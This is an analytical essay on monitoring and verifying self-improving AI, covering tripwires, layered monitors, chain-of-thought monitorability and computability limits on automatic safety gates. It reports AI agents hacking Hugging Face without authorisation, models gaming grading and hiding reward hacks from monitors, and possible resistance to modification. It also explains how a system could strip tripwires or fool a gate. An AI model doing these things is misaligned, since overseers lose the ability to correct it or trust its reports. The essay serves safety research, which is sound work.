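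## The case for and against relying on monitoring

Engineers who can't run three billion tests before installing a change could install it anyway, watch what happens and undo it if something goes wrong. They wouldn't have to prove anything about the AI's goals or list every danger in advance. But this works only if people notice each serious failure before it does lasting harm and can still reverse it.

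People manage most technology by monitoring it and correcting its mistakes. *Superintelligence 13* quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who expects the same to work for AI. He says machines will make mistakes, even big ones, as humans do, and "We keep correcting them." Kelly also thought AIs reprogramming themselves was the least likely of many scenarios. Agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine now routinely rewrite their own code, though only because people set them up to do it. Kelly's argument therefore has to hold for systems that may have changed since anyone last corrected them.

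### What to watch, and what to do about an alarm

Someone overseeing the cake-making robot could watch its arm. This requires no knowledge of how the robot works, but there may be little time to stop the arm once it does something alarming. If a language model controls the robot, the overseer could also read its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. References to the button may appear there well before the arm moves.

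Researchers can also look at the numbers a model computes as it runs and try to find patterns that accompany behaviour such as deception. These patterns don't depend on what the model writes. After retraining, though, the same pattern may mean something else, so the researchers would have to start again.

The overseer of a self-modifying system can monitor its changes as well as its behaviour. With a log of edits, the overseer can see that the robot has rewritten its camera software even if it behaves the same. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) built SAHOO, a framework for monitoring systems as they improve themselves. Its "Goal Drift Index" combines measures of meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution, and separate checks test whether safety-critical constraints still hold. Any drift detector needs a baseline. Comparing each version with the one before can miss a large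 drift made in small steps, while comparing each version with the original will also flag useful improvements.

A fixed program can check every action, but only for conditions somebody wrote down. A person can notice unexpected problems, but can't read the output of thousands of agents. Another language model is fast and can recognise problems that no rule covers, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it monitors.

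An alarm might only add a line to a log, or it might pause the system, restore an earlier version or end the project. In *Superintelligence 13*'s summary, Nick Bostrom's tripwires shut the system down. They can test its behaviour, its abilities or the content of its thinking without its knowledge. A tripwire on abilities suits self-modification well because it can go off before the system has used a new ability.

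One member of the reading group suggested that an AI should halt and wait for instructions whenever it was 99.95% sure that it had improved on its objective by at least 1%. People could then see where the improvements were heading while the damage was still small. An AI that halted after every 1% gain would stop about 70 times before it was twice as good. With gains of 30%, the size Christiano had in mind, it would stop only three times, but reviewers would have far more to examine at each stop.

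If the reviewers find a problem, they can restore a version from before it began. To do this, they have to keep saved copies where the system can't edit them and know which copy is good. Going back one version would not have removed the instruction that attackers planted in Hyperagents, because earlier versions carried it too. The longer a failure goes unnoticed, the more good changes the reviewers have to throw away along with the bad one.

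Monitoring also works only if the monitor is running. In 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the maker of the GPT models, hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) calls this arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of AI agents acting without authorisation. OpenAI has said that its monitor for written reasoning would probably have caught the activity, but the monitor was not running.

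### How much each extra monitor adds

Every monitor misses something, so people usually recommend having several. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together greatly reduce the risk of infection although none of them always works. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), everyone recommends layers and "nobody says what a layer is worth". If monitor i misses a failure with probability mᵢ, and the monitors fail independently, the probability that all k of them miss it is

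m₁ × m₂ × ⋯ × mₖ.

If two monitors each miss 10% of failures, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1% of failures. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the same calculation to argue for several imperfect safety techniques over a single very good one. A single technique might fail 1% of the time, whereas ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail only once in ten billion times.

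But if both monitors miss the same 10% of failures, the second adds nothing. For two monitors with the same miss rate m, and a correlation of ρ between their misses, the probability that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

With m = 10%, a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%.

Adding more monitors of the same kind also doesn't help with failures that none of them can detect. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of failures overall, and 2% of failures leave no trace in anything the monitors check. In the middle column below, the monitors are independent except on that 2%.

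| Number of monitors | Missed if fully independent | Missed if 2% are invisible to all | Missed if all miss the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 2.0% | 10% |

Adding more monitors of the same kind after the third gains very little. A monitor that checks something different would help more, even if it is not very good. One that caught half of the failures the others cannot detect would bring the total down to about 1%.

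AI monitors may be more alike than their developers want. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence from many pairs of models that more capable models make more correlated errors, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. If a self-improving AI supplies its own monitors, each monitor could therefore become less useful as the AI improves.

The comparison with infection also doesn't hold if the AI is trying to avoid notice, because a capable AI, unlike a virus, could study the defences and look for whatever all the monitors miss. The monitors would then fail together far more often than they did in tests. The *International AI Safety Report* itself warns that layered defences are unlikely to be enough on their own because they focus on preventing accidents.

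Adding monitors also adds false alarms. Suppose that one change in a thousand is bad, and that a monitor catches 90% of bad changes but also flags 1% of good ones. In 100,000 changes, it will catch 90 of the 100 bad ones and raise 999 false alarms. A second, independent monitor of the same quality would raise the number caught to 99 and the number of false alarms to nearly 2,000. Somebody has to investigate every alarm, and reviewers who have just dismissed ten false ones may check the next less carefully.

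### Fallback or core strategy?

In a 2013 discussion, a participant proposed surrounding an AI with many fallible precautions, including triggers that would signal that something was wrong with its goals. Yudkowsky replied that this was harder than it sounded, because an AI that can rewrite itself will keep a trigger only if it has a reason to. It must judge that, once the trigger goes off, letting people suspend and examine it is better than carrying on with what it would otherwise think best. Yudkowsky considered it a hard open problem to design goals that lead an AI to this judgement.

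Suppose the robot makes one good cake a day, cares only about the number of good cakes, and has to halt for a week for each examination. By its own standard, each halt means making seven fewer good cakes and achieves nothing, so an edit that removes the tripwire counts as an improvement. The makers could reward the robot for halting, but if the reward were worth more than seven cakes, the robot would have a reason to set off the tripwire on purpose. A system could also remove a tripwire without trying to avoid halts, for instance while deleting code that never seems to run.

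The evidence about current systems is mixed. Some researchers expect that an AI could resist modification if staying in operation helped it achieve its goals. *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) reports that investigators of the Hugging Face incident said the agents showed signs of this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it to do so. In rare cases during training, it did try to game its grading. A good result in such a test is reassuring about the model tested, but less so about a successor.

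Yudkowsky wanted people to use tripwires as fallbacks that might reveal an approach was unsafe while they could still abandon it. He objected to plans to detect a problem, correct it and declare the AI back on track. He thought such a plan was suicidal, though its supporters might give it an 80% chance of working.

A simple model shows why patching can be dangerous. Suppose each patch has a 50% chance of curing the problem, a 10% chance of merely hiding it from the monitor, and a 40% chance of doing neither. The engineers keep trying patches until the alarm stops. Because the alarm is their only evidence, they can't tell whether the last patch cured the problem or hid it, and there is a one-in-six chance that it only hid it. If they go through this with ten separate problems, the chance that they have cured all ten is about 16%.

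The participant who proposed the layers replied that an AI can't be more likely to get past two precautions than past either one alone, unless adding one weakens the other. Someone else answered that a superhuman AI would find a single flaw that no human would have thought of and use it to defeat every layer at once. The first participant said this ascribed magical powers to the AI. Another said the exchange missed Yudkowsky's point that no combination of precautions would make an AI with badly designed goals safe enough to build.

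The defender was right about the arithmetic. If extra layers reduce the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 30%, they are well worth having for someone who is going to build the AI anyway, but a 30% risk is still too high to justify building it.

Much of the disagreement was about speed. One participant thought there might be a period when AI systems were powerful but not yet superhuman, and people could keep them under control while others finished something more trustworthy. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that would rapidly outgrow its overseers. So far, events have fit the slower scenario better. Scribner reports that OpenAI has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments under human direction and correcting much of their own work. This gives people time to respond to alarms, though nobody knows for how long.

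Abandoning the approach after every alarm would be impractical. With 999 false alarms for every 90 real ones, a company that did so would never build anything. When Yudkowsky advised abandoning the approach, he had in mind a more reliable alarm, one that indicated failure with high probability or gave people a chance to trace what had gone wrong. It seems reasonable to repair a fault if engineers understand its cause and can confirm the repair with evidence they did not use in making it, such as readings from a monitor they had kept in reserve. If their only evidence is that the alarm has stopped, Yudkowsky's advice is much more persuasive.

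### Does written reasoning stay informative?

An accident at Google had much the same effect as a patch that hides a problem. Dragan and Popa describe a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

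If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who counted only the hacks it mentioned would have seen a fall from 89 to 80 and concluded that the training was working. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably made the model mention its hacks less often. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

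Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of models from the same starting point and never rewarded or penalised their reasoning. One model in each pair earned rewards for doing the task, and the other for doing something else. In one task, the prompt asked both models to stay within a word limit, but the second model earned a reward only by exceeding it. In another, the second model earned a reward for preferring answers from Gemini to answers from Claude, even though people liked them equally. A coding task rewarded it for programs that passed some tests and failed others.

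The models with flawed rewards hacked 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the others. Yan and Hewitt then gave another language model the task and the reasoning, but not the answer, and asked it whether the first model was pursuing the task as stated. The second model flagged only 18% of the hacks. Some models reasoned about staying within the word limit and then wrote three times that many words.

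A monitor with access to those answers could have counted the words, but many real tasks have no easy check. Even where a good check exists, monitoring such uninformative reasoning adds little. If their errors are independent, a monitor that misses 82% of hacks and one that misses 10% will together still miss 8.2%.

Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They showed a language model outputs that had earned different rewards, asked it to guess what was being rewarded, and added the best guess to the prompts during training. The trained models then often wrote down their actual aim, as in "We need to produce buggy solution". Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The guess could also be useful on its own, because developers who discover that they are rewarding buggy code can correct the reward. These experiments used fairly small open-weight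 models, so the exact figures may not apply to the largest systems.

Davies and Bearman list five conditions for monitoring written reasoning, and for each they propose something that developers should disclose.

| Condition | One way it can fail | What developers could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs written reasoning for complex tasks | It reasons in internal numbers instead | Access to the reasoning, and details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders |
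| People can read the reasoning | It drifts away from human language | A legibility score |
| The reasoning reflects the real computation | The model writes a justification afterwards | Results from a range of faithfulness tests |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak | The share of harmful behaviour that it misses |
| The reasoning adds something to watching actions | The advantage shrinks | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than without it |

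The first condition is already weakening. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The model can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Press reports suggested that its design lets it do more of its reasoning internally, but OpenAI has not definitively confirmed this. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models but that its reasoning is still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

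Davies and Bearman audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose. None of the three companies reports on all five conditions, but each condition has been covered by at least one. Most of the figures come from the companies' private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat. Disclosure also gives companies only a limited incentive to keep models monitorable, since OpenAI drew heavy criticism for Astra's reduced monitorability and released the model anyway.

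A model may also have an ability that weakens monitoring but that nobody has yet thought to measure. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling its own chain of thought, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark for it did not yet exist. A self-modifying system could change in this way between versions, so its overseers could not rely on the monitor's good score on the previous version. They would have to test the monitor again on every successor that had new weights or a new design.

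### Approving steps that people cannot follow

Companies could also require a person to approve each step of self-improvement. Conitzer worries that people will eventually stop understanding the process and let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. They would be like a judge deciding whether to grant bail to someone whom an opaque AI system has labelled "high-risk", who might never go against the label. If experienced judges defer to a fairly simple system in a familiar setting, people will find it much harder to contradict a superhuman AI about an even more capable successor.

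This is an argument by analogy, and Conitzer gives no figures for how often judges defer. But a person who always accepts the AI's assessment misses exactly what the AI misses, so they add nothing as a second monitor, even though they might still sign the approval form. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes the human expert as a source of independent verification, and warns that under full autonomy the expert drifts from "in the loop" to out of it.

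The volume of work makes this drift more likely. Scribner reports that AI collaborates on 90% of the work at Anthropic, so a person checking everything AI contributed to would have to check nearly all of the company's work. Companies could have other AI systems do some of the checking. Conitzer thinks some AI help with alignment research is a good idea, but calls fully automating it a contradiction in terms, because building the system that takes over would be the last piece of alignment work that people did.

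Conitzer also imagines asking a dog whether its family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can't give useful advice on that, but it can show whether it wants dinner or a walk first. Similarly, people may still be able to judge some requests, such as whether an AI should get more hardware or internet access, after they can no longer judge its technical proposals. Their approval means more if they are deciding these questions, with enough time to say no, than if they are endorsing a design they can't follow.

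### Where stronger safeguards should begin

People can't examine every change equally closely, so they need a way to decide which ones need more care. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. The suggestions included reducing cybersecurity weaknesses, gaining a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI, and ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the suggestions varied so much because the members were imagining very different outcomes.

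The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, notes that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. It has an initial grant of $875,000 to work on this problem. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to identify risk thresholds that people can act on, and to work out who should respond, and how, when a system crosses one. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, tries to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

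It makes sense to consider a model's configuration, because the same model can be much more dangerous in one than in another. An agent that edits its own tools in a sandbox, with a person approving each release, needs fewer safeguards than one that retrains its own weights and rewrites the test used to approve the result. A threshold based only on the model's abilities would require the same safeguards for both.

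OpenAI's framework classes AI self-improvement as "Critical" if OpenAI has a superhuman research-scientist agent, or if AI produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that nobody can measure this, because the framework doesn't define a generational improvement or say how many months are "several".

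The speed test also reacts slowly. OpenAI's example of the faster pace is one generation every four weeks. If "several months" means three, the company would produce about three generations before the test triggered, and each might be harder to monitor than the one before.

The same critique proposes halting development when an independent body finds that an AI can succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person two months. This threshold is much clearer, and an AI could reach it before any acceleration had lasted for months. But it depends only on what the AI can do, so an AI well below it could still have permission to rewrite its own gate.

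## Can any check tell safe changes from unsafe ones?

A gate has to judge programs that nobody has run before. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that limits how well any automatic gate can do this. The theorem does not rule out showing that a particular self-modifying AI is safe, although some people have concluded that it does.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem covers questions about what a program does, not how it is written. One such question is whether a program ever outputs the letter X, because two programs that always give the same outputs must get the same answer. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program is shorter than a thousand lines, because a long program and a short one may do the same thing.

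If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, then by Rice's theorem no checker can always finish and correctly determine, for every program, whether it behaves that way. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

A checker can still be right about many programs. It could answer "yes", "no" or "don't know" and never make a mistake, as long as it sometimes answers "don't know".

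The theorem applies to restrictions as well as values. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, give "Does this agent ever take an action outside its allowed safe set?" as an example of an undecidable question. Makers who give up on checking whether an AI will always act on human values, and check whether it will always obey a rule instead, therefore face the same limit. (Rice's theorem doesn't cover a definition of values that depends on what happens inside the AI as well as on its behaviour.)

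### Arbitrary programs and chosen ones

Mark Waser, a writer on machine ethics, argued that a system can have unbounded learning or provable properties, but not both. Yudkowsky replied that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas a designer can choose a program that people can prove safe.

Yudkowsky is right about Rice's theorem. Engineers don't need a verdict on every possible program. An AI could look for changes that seem useful, spend an hour trying to prove each one safe, and drop any for which it finds no proof. It would reject some safe changes, but the theorem doesn't imply that it would reject most of them. Steinhardt's suggestion that an AI should propose only changes that are easy to analyse relies on the same point.

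Waser's worry becomes more serious when the designer picks only the first program and the AI chooses the rest. If the AI may replace its program with whatever its learning suggests, the later programs are arbitrary again, and no checker can judge all of them correctly. To keep the advantage that Yudkowsky describes, the AI has to reject good programs that it can't prove safe, which limits what it can learn.

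That limit can be very loose, though. Suppose the cake-making robot may install any planner, but a simple shield, the filter, drops every command that would bring the arm within 10 cm of the button. Write F(p) for planner p running behind this filter. As with any shield whose assumptions hold, the guarantee covers every p, so p can keep learning forever and become something nobody understands.

A system can therefore learn without bound and still have a provable property if a fixed part of it, such as a filter, can enforce that property. Waser's dilemma does apply to properties that no filter can enforce, such as "the cakes will keep getting better", and to systems that can rewrite the filter.

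### The argument that containment is impossible

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied similar reasoning to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds. They imagined a control program that receives the AI's program R and a description D of the state of the world. The control program should run R on D unless doing so would harm people, so it needs a procedure Harm(R, D) that always predicts correctly whether harm will follow.

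They show that no such procedure exists:

1. Take any program T and any input I. Running T on I harms nobody, because T has no contact with the outside world.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then does something that harms people.
3. If T finishes, the new program goes on to do harm. If T runs forever, it never gets that far.
4. Harm could therefore reveal, for any T and I, whether T finishes.
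5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program and input. This is the halting problem. So Harm can't exist.

To connect this with superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, and that at least one of the operations available to it harms people. They considered restricting such a machine to the kinds of program that engineers know how to verify, but rejected this because they thought such programs could not handle problems as complex as epidemics, poverty and climate change, which people would want the machine to help with. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* announced the result to the public.

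The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) the month after the paper came out. The response makes Yudkowsky's point with an analogy. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, anyone can predict the behaviour of a program that only prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops.

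CSER also disputes the assumption about superintelligence. Engineers could build a very capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs as part of its work. Even a machine that could run any program would mostly run those that helped with its tasks. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program by following its instructions one at a time, but nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle. CSER adds that an AI may still be very hard to predict in practice.

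This reply is right about the mathematics, but one of its suggestions, forbidding unfamiliar programs, has become harder to follow because today's coding agents write and run new programs all the time. Engineers who want to keep that ability have to limit what those programs can access instead.

The original argument also depends heavily on its definition of containment, which requires the control program to allow every harmless run as well as block every harmful one. A controller that never runs R would prevent any harm from it, but would be useless. The proof shows that no controller can be both perfectly safe and perfectly permissive, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests.

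The controller must also decide before R runs, whereas a shield can act during the run. The shield lets the program from step 2 run T for any length of time and blocks the harmful operation if the program reaches it, so it doesn't have to determine whether T will finish. But it must detect the harmful operation when it comes. This is easy in the proof, where the operation is called HarmHumans, and much harder if the operation is sending an ordinary-looking email.

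Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions could make the rate of error arbitrarily small, though never zero. To show how hard even small programs can be to analyse, they discuss "busy beavers", which write as many symbols as possible for a program of their size and then stop. When they wrote, there were about 40 programs with five internal states that nobody could prove ran forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. People can therefore answer hard questions about particular programs, but this answer took decades even though each program fits in a table of ten instructions.

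Other papers draw broader conclusions from the same mathematics. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* argues that complete control of a superintelligence is impossible, and counts predicting everything the AI does as part of complete control. Safety doesn't require that much, since the arm in F(p) can't reach the button even if nobody can predict the planner. Haider's practical advice, to manage risk and accept a small rate of error, doesn't depend on the impossibility claim.

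### A program that is good if rejected and bad if accepted

*The Self-Improvement Problem* applies this mathematics to gates. For every automatic gate that always reaches a decision, it shows how to construct a proposal that the gate gets wrong.

The simplest version uses a very crude score. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. The current program p outputs 0, so it scores 0. A gate V looks at p and a proposed replacement q, and accepts or rejects q. Now let q be a program that follows these instructions:

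1. Work out whether V would accept q as a replacement for p.
2. If V would accept q, output 0.
3. If V would reject q, output 1.

If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so V is unsound because it has accepted a change that is not an improvement. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is better than p, so V is incomplete because it has rejected an improvement. V has to either accept or reject q, so it can't be both sound and complete.

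The program q can refer to itself because Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result from the theory of computation, guarantees that a program can work with a copy of its own code. For the argument to work, V must also finish every time, because q has to wait for V's verdict before it can output anything.

In the robot's case, q would be a planner that contains a copy of the gate. It runs this copy on itself, then presses the button if the copy approves and bakes a cake if not. The gate therefore either approves a planner that kills the puppy or rejects one that is safe.

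The argument assumes only that the score depends on the program's behaviour alone and that at least one program scores higher than another. The score could therefore measure how well a program serves human values, or it could be 1 for programs that obey a certain rule and 0 for programs that break it. The same construction therefore defeats a gate whether it checks for values or restrictions.

Rice's theorem already implies that no perfect gate exists. The construction also shows one way a gate can fail, which resembles an AI learning to satisfy its evaluator. A real system wouldn't need an exact copy of the gate. It could submit drafts to the gate, learn from earlier acceptances and rejections, or read the reviewers' comments.

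### Search, chance and secrecy

*The Self-Improvement Problem* also proves that no gate can search a list of proposals and return one improvement whenever the list contains any, even though this task doesn't require judging every proposal. The result still holds if the gate can read the code of the program that produces the list.

The proof uses a list with q first and copies of p everywhere else. This time q runs the searcher on the list and outputs 0 if the searcher picks q and 1 if it doesn't. If the searcher picks q, then q is not an improvement. If the searcher picks a copy of p or nothing, then q was the only improvement in the list and the searcher missed it.

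Letting the gate use randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always finishes, and gives the right answer with probability at least two thirds on every proposal. Because it always finishes, it can use only finitely many sequences of coin tosses on any one proposal. A program without randomness could try them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if this is at least one half. That program would always be right, which the earlier proof rules out.

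Keeping the gate's code secret can stop a proposer from building q on purpose, which makes it a useful defence against that kind of attacker. But the bad proposal q still exists, and the system may learn to predict the gate from its decisions. A gate that changes over time has the same weakness, because for every state it can be in, some proposal defeats it.

The theorems apply only to fully automatic procedures, so they don't cover a gate that consults a person. This doesn't show that people would make better decisions.

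### Limited tests, and how they drift

A gate can avoid this problem if its designers set limits in advance. They might run each program for at most T steps, consider at most B proposals, and skip any proposal that takes too long to generate. The searcher can then try the remaining proposals in turn and return the first program that scores higher than the current one within T steps. This search always finishes. It finds an improvement on this limited score if the list contains one, and otherwise returns nothing.

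The self-referring program q fails here because it runs out of time. To compute the verdict, q has to run the searcher, which runs programs for up to T steps each. This takes more than T steps in total, so q scores 0. The limits can differ between proposals, but the gate must be able to calculate them before it starts.

The proof assistant Lean has checked three of these results: no gate is both sound and complete, search doesn't avoid the problem, and limits restore the guarantee. The paper's proofs about randomised gates and repeated updates have no Lean version.

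But the guarantee covers only the limited score, which can keep rising while the system gets worse. Suppose a program can solve all ten tasks on a benchmark, but too slowly to finish any within the time limit. Each update raises its score by making it fast enough on one task, but leaves it unable to solve another at all.

| Updates | Solved in time | Solved too late to count | Not solved | Limited score | True score |
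|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every update because each one raises the limited score by one. Each update also lowers the true score by one, and after five updates the program can do only half of what it could at the start. No program in this example refers to itself or tries to cheat.

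The same thing can happen with safety. A robot might pass every ten-minute test while its behaviour in the second hour becomes more and more dangerous. *The Self-Improvement Problem* recommends occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger limit. In the example above, a slightly longer time limit would reveal all the slow successes, and the overseers would see the number of solved tasks falling. But nobody yet knows how fast a system could drift if it adapted to the schedule of these larger tests.

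*Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, reports a related problem in experiments with coding agents. An agent's score on a coding benchmark did not always match its potential for further self-improvement. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had low-scoring ancestors.

### What soundness costs

These theorems show that a sound gate must reject some improvements, but none of them rules out a sound gate. A gate that rejects every change is sound, and so is the Gödel machine's if its axioms are true.

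*The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that a gate requiring proof of each improvement misses infinitely many true improvements. A computer could list every change such a gate would accept by trying all possible proofs. No computer could list all the true improvements, because some of them replace a program that runs forever, and no general method can confirm that a program will run forever. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding those to the list would complete it, which is impossible.

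Rejecting infinitely many programs is less limiting than it sounds, because the gate may accept another program that gives the same improvement. For example, the program q outputs 1 because the gate rejected it. A program consisting only of the instruction "output 1" gets the same score, and a sound gate can easily accept it.

Something similar is true of many safety rules. Suppose a planner p never brings the arm near the button, but nobody can prove this. The gate can reject p and accept F(p), the same planner behind the filter. The filter would not drop any of p's commands, so F(p) moves the arm as p would, apart from a short delay. A gate that accepts only filtered planners is therefore sound, and it excludes no safe way of moving the arm.

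This doesn't work for every property. Suppose a gate checks programs that take a number and return a number, and must accept only those that finish on every input. If we number the programs it would accept 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can write a new program that, given n, runs accepted program n on input n and adds 1 to the result. The new program always finishes, but it differs from accepted program n on input n, for every n. The gate can't accept it however it is written, so here the system does lose an ability.

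Restrictions are easier to check than value alignment because a filter can enforce "never do this" one action at a time, as long as it can recognise the action. Human values include many aims of the form "always achieve this in the end", which a filter can't enforce because it can't detect at any single moment that the AI has failed.

Gates that judge changes by their measurable features must reject far more safe changes. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) studies gates that sort changes into safe and unsafe when the two groups overlap. Suppose a gate scores each change, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of the same width, with the safe average one standard deviation higher. To let through only one in a million unsafe changes, the gate must set its threshold about 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe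 average. This is still about 3.75 standard deviations above the safe average, so the gate accepts only about 87 in a million safe changes.

In the three systems that Scrivens measured, safe and unsafe changes were less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart. If both groups followed bell curves that close together, the same gate would accept only one or two safe changes in a million.

Scrivens also considers self-improvement that never stops. For the gate to have some chance of never accepting an unsafe change, its rates of wrong acceptance must have a finite sum, as in Yudkowsky's arithmetic. If the rate for change number n is at most c/nᵖ, where c is constant and p is greater than 1, the expected number of accepted improvements is also finite under mild conditions, so the system almost certainly stops improving at some point. Scrivens notes that rates that shrink more slowly, such as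 1/(n ln² n), can avoid this result, although improvements still become very rare.

A gate that verifies safety can avoid this trade-off. Suppose the present weights are safe by a margin m, and changing them by a distance r shifts the behaviour by at most L × r. Every change smaller than m/L is then safe, so the gate can accept these and reject the rest. Scrivens tried this on changes to 147,456 adjustable numbers in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The gate accepted about 35% of the safe changes and no unsafe ones, but the guarantee of safety relied on an estimate of L. With a proven value of L, the method worked for at most 17,408 numbers.

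### Building only from machines that halt

Instead of trying to check arbitrary programs, engineers could restrict which programs they build. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose starting with components proved to have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. They also propose requiring every system to stop after a finite number of steps.

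Many neural networks already halt on every input because they carry out a fixed number of calculations. If the input always has L bits, a checker could in principle try all 2ᴸ possible inputs. For a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, that is about 10²³⁶ inputs, far too many to try. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to have a separate program judge each output and replace any unacceptable one with a safe default. This is the same method as the robot's filter, and it requires the network to halt because otherwise there would be no output to judge.

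Agents are harder to check because they run a model in a loop that may never end. The proposal is to add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. There should be few enough final states, perhaps 32, for experts to examine each one.

The 2025 version also suggests a penalty that grows with running time until it outweighs any possible reward. Unlike a counter outside the AI, this penalty depends on the AI's goals. It is guaranteed to stop the AI only if the AI pursues the utility function its designers wrote, which is one of the things they wanted to check.

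Halting alone doesn't make safety decidable. For example, a program could receive a number n, run another program T for n steps, and press the button if T has finished by then. This program always stops, but to determine whether any value of n would make it press the button, a checker would have to determine whether T ever finishes. The checker therefore also needs a limit on the inputs, which the fixed value of L provides. Melo and colleagues also stress that a system that always halts isn't necessarily aligned, though it is possible in principle to find out whether it is.

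Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that restricting AI to finite machines that halt moves the problem without solving it. A checker can examine any one finite machine in principle, but there may be too many cases to check in practice, as there are in chess. A self-modifying AI might also turn into any of a vast range of machines, and by a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, no algorithm can decide every question about what holds for all finite structures.

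Gumbau Mezquita also applies Rice's theorem to whether a self-modification preserves safety, and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be permanently certified as safe. The paper calls verifiably safe AGI "a structural tension between two properties that cannot be jointly maximised".

The robot with the filter is a counterexample to the general conclusion. Its planner can change every day, and one proof covers every version as long as the filter stays in place. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem need not apply if the AI may choose only from a small, fixed set of modifications, though this would somewhat limit its self-improvement. But the set doesn't have to be small, since the filter works with infinitely many planners.

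The paper also infers too much from its theorem about self-modification. It concludes that even when people know a system is safe now, no algorithm can tell whether the next modification will keep it safe. But the theorem concerns a checker that starts without that information. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it finishes on every input, and the modification makes every program run forever on all inputs except 0. Anyone who knows that a program is safe now can therefore tell that the modified version won't be.

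The conclusion does hold for some other modifications. For example, an edit might activate a routine that the program already contains but has never used, and no algorithm can determine for every such routine whether it is safe.

Another theorem in the paper shows that a verifier that checks a system's behaviour only on a finite set of inputs can approve every version of a system that misbehaves on all other inputs. Testing has this weakness, but a verifier that reads the code does not, because a proof about the filter covers all inputs.

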